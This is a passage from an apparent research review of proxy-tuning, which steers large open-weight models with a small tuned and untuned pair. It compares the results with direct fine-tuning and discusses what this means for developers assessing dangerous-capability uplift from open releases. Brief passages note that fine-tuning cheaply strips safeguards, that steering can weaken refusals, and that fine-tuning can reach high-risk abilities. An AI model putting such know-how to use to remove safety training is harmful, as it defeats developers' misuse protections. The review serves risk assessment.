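Anyone can run LoRA on an open-weight model, so the main obstacle is computing time. On the same four chips, LoRA training of the 70-billion-parameter model took 39 hours for arithmetic and 459 hours for trivia, about 15 times as long as full fine-tuning of the small model. Steering saves a hobbyist a lot of computing time, but 39 hours on four chips would hardly deter a company that wanted a large arithmetic model, and LoRA would give it a better one (63.0 against 53.9 for steering).

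### Why code gained so little

For code, the small tuned model was the Python version of Code Llama 7B. Meta made it by further training its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on general code and then on Python. This is much more training than a few thousand worked examples would provide.

The steered 70-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than this small model on CodexEval and 3.0 points lower on DS-1000, a set of Python problems from the question site Stack Overflow. CodexEval has 164 problems and Liu and colleagues sampled 200 from DS-1000, so the differences are about three and six problems respectively. Adding the 70-billion-parameter model therefore seems to have made no clear difference. The steered 13-billion-parameter model scored 10.8 points lower than the small model on DS-1000, which is harder to attribute to chance.

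The directly tuned 70-billion-parameter code model scored 89.2 on CodexEval and 67.6 on DS-1000. Training on code could therefore improve the large model a lot, but steering achieved almost none of that improvement beyond what the small code model could already do.

The regrouped formula, applied to these models, suggests a reason:

steered logits = small code model + (70-billion-parameter base − 7-billion-parameter base)

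The bracketed term includes anything extra the larger model learned about code in pretraining. The small code model has since been trained on a great deal more code, so it may already have learned most of this. Where the bracketed term and the small code model favour different tokens, adding the term may make a worse token more likely. The sum also omits anything the large model would have learned from further training on code.

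This explanation expands on a suggestion by Liu and colleagues, which they didn't test directly. Alternatively, heavy training may have moved the small model so far from its base that the difference between them no longer suited the large model. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Trivia is close to the opposite case. Short answers to trivia questions look much like what a base model would write, so the small trivia model probably learned more about the expected form of an answer than about the world. The bracket can then supply facts the small model lacks.

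Both results fit the theoretical expectation that steering works worst where fine-tuning adds a lot of new material. That pattern would be fairly good news for developers who want to withhold a specialised model, but the evidence comes from one family of code models and two rather small tests.

### Which tokens change

Liu and colleagues also compared steered models with their base models token by token. With the chat pair, steering changed the base model's first choice at 13.5% of positions on GSM and 24.6% on ToxiGen, with AlpacaFarm and TruthfulQA in between. On all four tests, it changed the earliest tokens most. Steering only the first few tokens had limited effect, because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly once steering stopped.

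For GSM, they split each equation at the equals sign. Steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side, where the model has to select what to calculate, but by only 0.056 on the right, where it states the result. They conclude that steering contributes more to formulating reasoning steps than to stating facts.

That seems broadly right, but the comparison exaggerates it. Once a model has written "16 − 3 =", only one continuation is correct, and the base model probably gives it a high probability already, so steering has less room to raise it.

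On TruthfulQA, many of the words that gained most were stylistic, such as "Here", "Additionally" and "While". Others belonged to phrases for correcting a misconception or declining to answer.

These results describe what steering adds to the large base model. Assessing uplift also requires knowing what it adds to the small tuned model, which may be rather different. In Mitchell and colleagues' cauliflower answer, for instance, one of the few large shifts was in the number of calories. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the arithmetic above. A user with a large base model gains mostly style and the habit of writing out steps, while a user who already has the small tuned model gains mostly knowledge.

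### Whose facts

Mitchell and colleagues tested this more systematically. Their emulated fine-tuning uses the same formula as proxy-tuning, so the two sets of results can be read together, but the scoring differs. Their scale runs from zero for the small tuned model to one for the large tuned model, so each score is a share of the gap between the two.

The experiments used three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, whose largest model has 180 billion parameters) and two sets of 256 prompts. One set came from chatbot conversations, the other from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On average, steering a large base model with a small pair achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large tuned one. It also improved helpfulness, but by less.

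They then reversed the sizes, applying the difference from a large pair to a small base model, which mainly improved helpfulness. Someone without the large tuned model can't use this combination, because computing the difference requires that model. But the result indicates that they would still get most of the facts from the public base model, and would lack the part of the helpfulness that comes only from fine-tuning a large model.

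Helpfulness results are better on AlpacaFarm, where the gain is 70% of the remaining gap. However, AlpacaFarm measures something slightly different, and the small and large chat models score so close together that small changes in their scores would shift that percentage considerably.

The 70% for facts is also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4 did all the grading. It counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. Mitchell and colleagues compared its grades with those of human graders on 100 answers and found that the two agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. By GPT-4's count about half the answers did, so random guesses would have agreed with it about half the time. Mitchell and colleagues then examined 30 of the disagreements closely and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. GPT-4 was probably a better grader than the hurried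 humans, but this check was not independent, since Mitchell and colleagues were judging a grader they had used themselves.

The samples are also small. Steered Llama 2 models made about 0.3 errors per answer, which comes to fewer than 80 errors in 256 answers. Averaging over three model families and two sets of prompts helps. The Llama 1 comparison wasn't like for like, though, because the steered base model had 65 billion parameters and the largest tuned model available had 33 billion.

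In these experiments, the extra facts came from the large model. Liu and colleagues tried to pass facts the other way, from a pair of small models to GPT-3.5. They took 3,531 multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023, retrieved ten articles for each and trained a small Llama model further on the articles. OpenAI revealed only the five most probable tokens at each step, so Liu and colleagues reweighted only the four answer letters.

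The extra training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering with the pair then raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, a statistically significant gain of about 80 questions. GPT-3.5 was already the best single model in the combination, so all 2.3 points count as a gain over the best single model.

But the setup favored the fine-tuned model, because Liu and colleagues chose the training articles by searching for the test questions. They describe this as a cheap stand-in for training on recent web pages in general. Anyone who had the right ten articles could also have pasted them into GPT-3.5's prompt, which would probably have helped more. Without that comparison, it's hard to call the result counterfactual uplift.

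### Newer model families

All the models above date from 2023 or earlier. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) tried proxy-tuning on four model families, including Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, as a baseline for their own method. They used eleven classification and question-answering tests, such as sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and answering science questions. The table gives average accuracy, and its last two columns are calculated from those averages.

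| Family and sizes | Large, untuned | Small, fully tuned | Steered | Large, fully tuned | Gap closed | Steered minus small tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion | 55.92 | 85.33 | 84.92 | 88.58 | 89% | −0.41 |
| Mistral, both 7 billion | 77.22 | 87.53 | 81.85 | 90.38 | 35% | −5.68 |
| Qwen3, 8 and 14 billion | 84.86 | 90.81 | 84.03 | 92.56 | −11% | −6.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14 and 32 billion | 79.26 | 90.81 | 87.46 | 94.08 | 55% | −3.35 |

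The small tuned model beat the steered large model in every family. For Llama 2, steering closed 89% of the gap, almost exactly the widely cited figure, but the steered model still did slightly worse than the small tuned model alone.

On Qwen3, steering even made the large model slightly worse. One likely reason is that the untuned 14-billion-parameter model was no better at these tests than the untuned 8-billion-parameter one, which averaged 85.58. Steering corrects the small tuned model by the difference between these two, and here that difference was not useful.

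The experiment puts steering at a disadvantage in several ways. The answers are short labels, which a small model can learn to produce very well from examples. The model sizes are close together, and in the Mistral case identical. The Mistral and DeepSeek models had already been tuned for instructions or reasoning, so they weren't base models in the usual sense.

Steering compares better when the small models are tuned with LoRA, which made them less accurate. It is then 2.41 points ahead for Llama 2 and 1.90 ahead for DeepSeek, but still behind for Mistral and Qwen3. These results are a fairly convincing failure to replicate the idea that steering generally beats its best component. They are weaker evidence about a very large base model writing long answers.

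Xie and colleagues also tested a variant that trains the small model specifically to steer the large one. During training, the large untuned model's logits are added to the small model's and the small untuned model's are subtracted, so the small model learns to make the combined output correct. This turned the losses into modest gains in three of the four families. The combination beat the fully tuned small model by 1.08 points for Llama 2, 0.95 for Qwen3 and 1.94 for DeepSeek, but trailed it by 0.78 for Mistral.

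This usually requires querying the large model for every training example. Xie and colleagues' method gets similar accuracy with about 1.5% of the queries by using a statistical model to predict the large model's other outputs. A developer that tested its base model only with existing small pairs could therefore underestimate what a purpose-built pair would do.

The best recent result for steering comes from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, which used a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. On GSM, the base model alone scored 55.3%, the small tuned model alone scored 51.9%, and the steered model scored 76.6%, which is 21.3 points above the base model. Each score has a margin of error of less than 3 points. The test included five worked examples, so the base model wasn't at the disadvantage it had in the original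 Llama 2 experiments.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the steered model scored 59.5%, against 27.8% for the base model and 35.2% for the small tuned one. The MMLU prompt had no worked examples, and the base model did barely better than guessing among four options, so a good part of the gain may come from getting the model to answer in the required form. The comparison did not include a directly tuned Llama 3.1, so it is unknown how far steering closed the gap between the base model and a directly tuned one.

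It's not obvious why this pair worked so much better than the ones in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The large model was eight times the size of the small ones, which probably helped, since Liu and colleagues saw bigger gains when the difference in size was bigger. The kind of test may matter just as much, because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering on both GSM and MMLU.

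## Experiments on reasoning

Long maths problems are a harder test of steering than trivia or short instructions, because a solution can run to thousands of tokens and one wrong token can spoil everything after it. In one problem Zhang and colleagues describe, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Their steered model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 counters wins, but soon afterwards it listed 21 among the losing positions, which hid the pattern that solves the problem. It then checked positions one by one until it ran out of space.

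It's also less clear what the small pair has to pass on. Models usually learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, or by imitating another model trained this way. They learn habits such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working. These habits help only at the right moment, and a small pair's logits may not shift when the large model should check a result or change approach.

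These experiments are closer to the case that should worry a developer, because third parties made most of the small tuned models. The Chinese company Alibaba published the Qwen2.5 base models. Ouyang and colleagues took their tuned maths models from SimpleRL-Zoo and their tuned code model from Code-R1, which are both separate projects. Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. DeepSeek trained a small Alibaba maths model on 800,000 worked solutions from its much larger R1 model. Alibaba could not have tested any of these combinations before publishing its base models, because the tuned models didn't exist yet.

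### Reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models

Ouyang and colleagues steered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with pairs of three sizes. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the base model scored 68.6. Steering raised this to 73.7 with the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, 79.0 with the 7-billion and 80.7 with the 14-billion. SimpleRL-Zoo's directly trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.3, so the largest pair closed 95% of the gap.

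As with the Llama 2 chat models, the small tuned model can do much of this alone. The table gives Ouyang and colleagues' results for the 14-billion-parameter pair. P is the score of the tuned 14-billion-parameter model alone, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Test | Problems | B | P | C | T | Gap closed | C − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95% | +2.5 |
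| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 62% | +3.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74% | +6.5 |
| Minerva | 272 | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 105% | +2.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88% | +0.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 85% | +0.7 |

Steering closes 85% of the gap on average, and the tuned 14-billion-parameter model closes about 65% without steering. Steering scores higher than that model on all six tests, which is better than Xie and colleagues found for classification, but the average gain is small, at 2.7 points.

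AIME, an American high-school math competition, is the hardest test here and leaves the most room for improvement. On AIME, steering closes only 30% of the gap between the small tuned model and the directly tuned large model. If a developer had withheld the large tuned model, steering would have been a poor substitute for it on this test.

The AIME figures are unreliable, though, because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Ouyang and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at every problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from the choice of problems. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model even outscored the tuned 14-billion-parameter one, by 15.6 to 14.4.

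The base model's score is even less reliable. Ouyang and colleagues ran the base models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but sampled from the tuned and steered models. The base model scored 3.3 on AIME, which means it solved one problem. When Zhang and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem from the same base model, it scored 14.6. Using 14.6 in the formula would cut the gap closed on AIME from 62% to 28%. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the 28% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that some of the reported recovery is an artefact of how the base model was run. The gain over the best public part would barely change, because the small tuned model already scored 14.4.

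The smallest pair may be better than it looks. Ouyang and colleagues note that their prompt did not match the one in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training, and they blame this for its weaker results. (They also print a recovery of 84% for this pair on Minerva, where their own scores give 33%.)

When Ouyang and colleagues added the differences from all three pairs to the 32-billion-parameter model, it scored about 75.6 on MATH500, well below the 80.7 it reached with the largest pair alone. They suspect that the pairs had all learned much the same behaviour. This was a quick trial within one model family, so it is weak evidence about pairs that specialise in different things.

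Two further experiments lack the scores needed to judge uplift. An 8-billion-parameter pair raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model's score from 26.2 to 33.1 on MATH500, from 56.1 to 82.2 on GSM8K, and by 1.2 to 4.4 points on the other four tests. Ouyang and colleagues think the two big gains may come from the small model's training, which included problems from the same two collections. On code, a 7-billion-parameter pair raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over three tests from 62.1 to 66.5. Neither experiment reports scores for the small tuned model alone or for a directly tuned large model, so the small model could already have offered most of the gains.

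### Why a few tokens can decide an answer

Ouyang and colleagues base their explanation for these results on the comparison described earlier, in which an untuned model reads a tuned model's solution and predicts each next token. They call the share of correct predictions the path coverage rate. Across 50 sampled solutions to MATH500 problems, the rate was 96.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 95.6% for the 14-billion and 95.2% for the 32-billion.

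The two models are less alike than 95% agreement suggests, because the procedure corrects the untuned model after every disagreement, whereas on its own the model would continue from its own choice. At 95.2% agreement, the models disagree about once every 21 tokens. The directly tuned model's solutions to MATH500 problems average about 660 tokens, so a typical solution contains around 30 disagreements. If one of these falls on the word that begins a check, the untuned model, working alone, skips the check and carries its mistake through to the answer.

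But most of the disagreements must be harmless. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the measurement with the steered 32-billion-parameter model, the rate of agreement rose only from 95.2% to 96.4%. Steering had removed about a quarter of the disagreements, yet with the best pair it closed 95% of the gap in accuracy. The remaining disagreements were probably differences in wording, or places where several continuations would have worked.

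Ouyang and colleagues take the high rate as evidence that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of any written solution is predictable from the previous line, including the algebra that follows a clever substitution. The substitution may take only five tokens, so a model that had learned a completely new technique could still have a path coverage rate above 95%.

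### Long reasoning from a very small pair

SimpleRL-Zoo's models write fairly short solutions. Zhang and colleagues tried to transfer a more drastic change, the long, self-correcting style of DeepSeek's R1, to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. On AMC problems, steering lengthened the model's average answer from 835 tokens to 4,343. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' scores, each averaged over eight attempts. The directly tuned model is DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter version, and the last column is the third score minus the better of the first two.

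| Test | 32B untuned | 1.5B tuned | Steered | 32B directly tuned | Gain over better part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 | +0.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | +5.0 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 | +7.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 | +4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 | +5.8 |

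On average, steering closed 30% of the gap to DeepSeek's model and 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, a weaker model that another group had tuned on only 1,000 examples. Both figures are far below Ouyang and colleagues' 85%, but the average gain over the better part alone is 5.0 points, nearly twice theirs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model is weak enough to leave a lot of room for improvement.

GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The small tuned model scored 28.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it can't have supplied much scientific knowledge. Steering with it still raised the large model's score by 4.9 points, or about ten questions. The large model presumably knew the relevant science already and used it better when it reasoned for longer. But steering closed only 26% of the gap on this test.

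The code result also suggests that habits of reasoning transfer where specialised knowledge did not. When Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 with a heavily trained code model, the result was almost no better than the code model alone. In this experiment, the small model is much worse at code than the large one, but steering still helps.

Making the large model write more is not enough to get these gains. Zhang and colleagues tried budget forcing, which inserts a word such as "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop. On AIME 2025, this lengthened answers to about 8,000 tokens, but the score fell from 8.3 to 7.1.

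Steering at this distance is sensitive to its settings. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the AMC score fell to 36.6 when they halved the strength and to 41.9 when they raised it by half, both well below the unsteered model's 57.2. The score was 50.9 when they also steered the first 100 tokens of each answer, which they otherwise left unsteered. They compared these settings on the same problems they report results for, so the AMC gain may be slightly overstated.

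These gains are all measured against the individual models in the combination. The directly tuned 32-billion-parameter models were also public, and DeepSeek's averaged 60.2, compared with 42.5 for the steered model. Anyone who could download DeepSeek's model had no reason to steer the base model instead, so the counterfactual uplift was zero. The experiment does estimate how much steering would have helped if DeepSeek had released only its small model.

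Zhang and colleagues also steered DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model itself. The small pair consisted of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model and DeepScaleR, which another group made from it with further reinforcement learning. The score rose from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025. This would be a gain over everything in the comparison, but the increases amount to four and seven extra correct answers out of 240 on each test, which could easily be luck.

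### A good solver and a good guide

Zhang and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to guide the 32-billion-parameter one. They had both models attempt problems from the MATH training set and collected cases where one was right and the other wrong. Using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another, they trained the small model to prefer the right solution whichever model had written it. The 10,000 pairs therefore included examples of the small model fixing the large one's errors and of it leaving the large one's correct work alone.

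This raised the average over the six tests slightly, from 42.5 to 43.5, with most of the improvement in maths. GPQA went from 41.8 to 42.4, and the code score dropped from 54.1 to 52.4, probably because all the training problems were mathematical.

Training required both cases where the small model had been right and cases where the large model had been right. On AMC, the full mixture scored 63.7, compared with 62.2 for the original pair. Training only on cases where the small model had been right gave 57.2, and using only those where the large model had been right gave 51.9. According to Zhang and colleagues, simply fine-tuning the small model on its own correct solutions made it better at solving problems, but the steered score fell to 55.6.

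So a small model can get better at maths and worse at guiding a larger one. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Allspark*, using a technique in which the models share text instead of logits. A small model, called the teacher, and a larger model take turns writing parts of one solution, and the larger model writes the final answer. During training, a frozen copy of the small model stands in for the larger one, and the teacher earns a reward when the copy's final answer is correct.

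Liang and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 4-billion-parameter partner. On maths, the partner scored 96.9 alone, 89.8 with a teacher that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning, and 96.1 with the specially trained teacher. On logic, the corresponding scores were 81.2, 79.6 and 82.8. Each test had 128 questions, so the only gain over the partner alone, on logic with the specially trained teacher, was two questions. The drop in maths with the ordinary teacher was about nine questions, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

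Both results add to Xie and colleagues' evidence that tests with existing small pairs can understate what a purpose-built pair would achieve, though the improvements so far are modest.

### Models from different publishers

Zhang and colleagues used the same DeepSeek model and its Alibaba base, with the vocabulary mapping described earlier, to steer three large models from other families: Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), OLMo 2 from the research institute Ai2 (32 billion) and LG's EXAONE 3.5 (32 billion). All three improved on MATH500, and EXAONE gained the most, at 25.9 points.

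The EXAONE combination has parts from three publishers, none of whom needed to cooperate with the others. The evidence for it is fairly thin. It covers one maths test with a single greedy answer per problem, and the gains are over the large models, not over DeepSeek's small one. The large models were also already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with their base versions.

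Sharing text removes the vocabulary problem. Liang and colleagues trained a teacher from Inkling-Small, a model by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and paired it with large models from two other publishers. They tested the combinations on 96 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask for the rule behind a set of coloured grids. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained 11.5 points. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points in its medium reasoning mode and 5.2 in its full mode.

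Some of this may come from the procedure. When a shared solution reached its length limit, the program stopped the reasoning and prompted for an answer, whereas a large model working alone had to reach an answer without that prompt. The teacher, Inkling-Small, is also fairly large despite its name, with 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token.

The effect of steering can be trained into a single model, which removes the need to run several models together. Liang and colleagues describe a 2026 method called W2S-OPD, which adds the difference between two small models' logits to a large model's logits and then trains the large model to imitate the result. The user then has an ordinary derivative and can discard the small models. Steering alone avoids this training, which requires running and updating the large model.

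### How far apart the models can be

Most studies of the gap in ability between the small and large models conclude that a narrow gap is better. Ouyang and colleagues base this conclusion on how much of the gap was closed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a method that trains the large model. The method uses the difference between a small model before and after tuning to generate good answers, then fine-tunes the large model on them. A 7-billion-parameter model improved much more at following instructions with a teacher of the same size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

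The results differ when we measure the combination's gain over its best part, meaning the model within it that scores highest on each test. The figures below are averages over six tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Large model | Small pair | Gap closed | Gain over best part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 14 billion | 7 billion | 84% | +1.1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 32 billion | 14 billion | 85% | +2.7 |
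| Ouyang and colleagues | 32 billion | 7 billion | 63% | +2.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 billion | 1.5 billion | 30% | +5.0 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, moving from the 7-billion-parameter pair to the 14-billion-parameter one raises the gap closed from 63% to 85% but adds almost nothing to the gain, because the steered model and the pair's tuned model improve by about the same amount. The last row uses other tests and a different kind of tuning, so its 5.0 isn't strictly comparable, but it does show that a pair 21 times smaller than its target can be useful.

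A wide gap isn't good in itself, because a weak small model is easy to beat and the steered model may still be far from what direct tuning would achieve. When Zhang and colleagues steered the base model with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it scored 35.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 22.5 when they used the smaller one. They don't give the 7-billion-parameter model's own score, so the gain over it is unknown.

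The answer also depends on which other models are public. SimpleRL-Zoo released a tuned 14-billion-parameter model alongside its 7-billion-parameter one. The 32-billion-parameter base steered by the 7-billion-parameter pair beats that 14-billion-parameter model by less than 0.2 points on average, so steering is not worth the effort for someone who can download any of them.

### Asking the base model many times

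A simpler way to get more out of a large base model is to ask it the same question repeatedly. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier version, the untuned 32-billion-parameter model solved 14.6% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt but 40.0% within eight attempts. With a single attempt, the steered model solved 22.5% and DeepSeek's directly tuned model solved 45.8%.

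Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its SimpleRL-Zoo version on MATH500 under 24 sampling methods, using the same method for both models each time. With one, two or four attempts, the base model did not catch up with the tuned model under any method. It caught up under two methods with eight attempts and under 13 methods with 16 attempts.

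They then asked how many attempts the base model needs to match a given number by the tuned model with its default sampling method, now letting the base model use a different method or a more elaborate search. Their rule is

base attempts ≈ α × (tuned attempts)^β

where α depends on the model and the type of test, and β on the type of test alone. For MATH500 they set β at 0.6, so doubling the tuned model's attempts means multiplying the base model's by only about 1.5. The tuned model's advantage therefore shrinks as both get more tries. For GPQA and a test of following instructions, β is 1 and the advantage stays in proportion.

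With this rule, Sun and colleagues predicted the tuned 7-billion-parameter model's pass rates to within 3.4 percentage points on average across four tests, but a simpler baseline was statistically just as good. The rule also predicts poorly on AIME, where β is set to 0. When they extended the number of AIME attempts to 256, the average error grew to 12.5 points. They attribute this to the rule allotting the base model too few attempts, not to a limit on what the base model can find.

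They think much of the gain from this kind of training is efficiency, meaning that the tuned model finds sooner what the base model would have found eventually. This seems right for SimpleRL-Zoo, whose training is fairly light, but it may not hold for heavier training. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study, ProRL, in which prolonged reinforcement learning produced solutions to problems that the base model failed even with many attempts. A developer with a large training budget therefore can't assume that its tuned model only finds the base model's solutions faster.

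Repeated sampling also weakens one argument for steering. On AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues' steered model solved more problems in four attempts than the base model did in sixteen, which they call a fourfold gain in efficiency. But steered answers are much longer. By the average lengths in the earlier version, four steered answers take about 24,000 tokens and sixteen base answers about 18,000, and each steered token takes more computation to produce, so the gain disappears when efficiency is measured in computation.

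Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. A programmer with a good set of tests can pick out the attempt that works, but someone who needs a laboratory procedure and can't check it gets sixteen candidates and little idea which to trust. A higher score on a single attempt is far more useful to that person, which gives steering an advantage over sampling.

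Steering and sampling also work together. Ouyang and colleagues found that, with up to 32 attempts per problem, their steered 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat the directly tuned one on all six maths tests. When they instead took the most common answer from each set of attempts, which requires no checker, the steered model was still clearly behind on AIME and AMC.

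## Developers' tests: direct fine-tuning as the comparison

Anyone who can download a large open-weight model can also train it instead of steering it with a pair of small models, and direct fine-tuning beat steering in most of the experiments that included both. The small pair therefore adds something only when the user can't afford to fine-tune the large model directly, or when the small model was trained using data or methods that the user can't get.

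Developers can use the same comparison as a shortcut. They can't test every pair that somebody might publish, but before release they can train their own large model as far as possible towards a dangerous ability. OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight release. If direct fine-tuning is the stronger technique, a model that stays below the danger level after such training should also stay below it when someone steers it. This argument is good, but it has gaps.

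### What direct fine-tuning costs

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argued that falling fine-tuning costs would make published weights more hazardous. Some of the research they cite makes training cheaper. LoRA cut the number of parameters to train in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by a factor of about 10,000, with no apparent loss of performance. Combining LoRA with lower-precision weights reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold.

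Other research lets groups split the work of fine-tuning. One group can tune a base model for a language while another tunes the same base for a task, and the combination can then do the task in that language. Chan and colleagues thought this might eventually produce a single model with expert skills from several fields, but called the idea highly speculative. The gains from steering are modest and haven't made the idea much less speculative.

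In December 2025, Thinking Machines opened Tinker, its paid fine-tuning service, to everyone. The user writes a script as if for a single processor, and the service spreads the work over many chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement lists Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, among the models on offer.

Tinker charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists training for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at $0.40 per million tokens, rising to $0.44 in July 2026. For Inkling, Thinking Machines' own 975-billion-parameter model, the third-party site LLM Reference lists $4.68 per million output tokens. The table assumes that training tokens cost the same as output tokens, which is a guess. The two training sets have the same number of examples as those used for s1.1-32B and DeepSeek's small reasoning models, but the lengths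 of the examples are also assumptions.

| Training set, used once | Tokens | Qwen3, 8 billion | Inkling, 975 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens | 10 million | $4 | $47 |
| 800,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens | 4 billion | $1,760 | $18,720 |

Even if the guess for Inkling is several times too low, a small company could afford the larger run. Huynh estimates that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting chips directly, though it is cheap for large models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

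Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to write many attempts at each problem and something has to grade them. For comparison, OpenAI's *How billing works for the RFT API* prices training for o4-mini, a closed model, at $100 per hour, so a 100-hour run would cost $10,000 before grading charges.

Removing safeguards is much cheaper than adding skill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals, but people with access to the weights can already do this by training the model directly.

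### Where a small pair still adds something

Steering the large model avoids the need to train it but still requires the hardware to run it. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the standard version of Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes of chip memory, or sixteen of NVIDIA's H200 chips or eight of its newer B300s. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes, or eight H200s.

Steering Inkling requires its logits for every token. Commercial services usually reveal few or none of them, so in practice the user has to run the model on owned or rented chips. Hosted fine-tuning removes that requirement, so for the very largest models, direct fine-tuning may be possible for people who can't steer. This is the reverse of the usual argument for steering.

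Steering has a practical advantage for people who can run the large model but not train it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model takes eight 80-gigabyte chips, or 20 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, fully fine-tuning Inkling would take about 19.5 terabytes, nearly ten times what it takes to run. But LoRA needs far less memory, and Tse and colleagues count it among the ordinary tools of a skilled developer with a single machine. Steering's advantage is therefore limited to people who have little hardware beyond what they need to run the large model, or who have no experience of training.

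Hosted fine-tuning also comes with supervision. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* notes that a provider can monitor use, keep its guardrails in place and revoke access. A user with a forbidden purpose would have to work on private hardware, where a ready-made LoRA adapter saves some effort. How much it saves depends on how hard that user would find LoRA training, which is probably not very hard for a competent team.

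The case for steering is stronger when the small model was trained using something the user can't buy, such as private data, a good automatic grader or access to a better model. Meta released one example, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it is an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that Meta distilled from its larger Muse, meaning that Meta trained the small model to imitate the large one. An outsider without access to the larger model could not have repeated that training, however much they spent.

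Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that one of the larger Muse models reached the company's "high risk" threshold in at least one area before mitigations, and that the remaining risk afterwards was moderate or lower. The case illustrates how a small public model can carry training from a much more capable one, though it is not evidence that any dangerous ability passed to Muse Glimmer, which Meta intended for work such as coding and document analysis. To use such a model for proxy-tuning, a user would also need a suitable untuned version of it.

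Even then, the user could instead have the specialist write examples and train the large model on them. Developers already train on data from each other's models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Steering is quicker to try. It may also still be better for some tasks, because a small specialist's examples will contain its mistakes, whereas steering lets the large model override some of them.

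### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers used to assess open-weight releases mostly by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. Working at OpenAI, they fine-tuned gpt-oss to find out how dangerous it could become.

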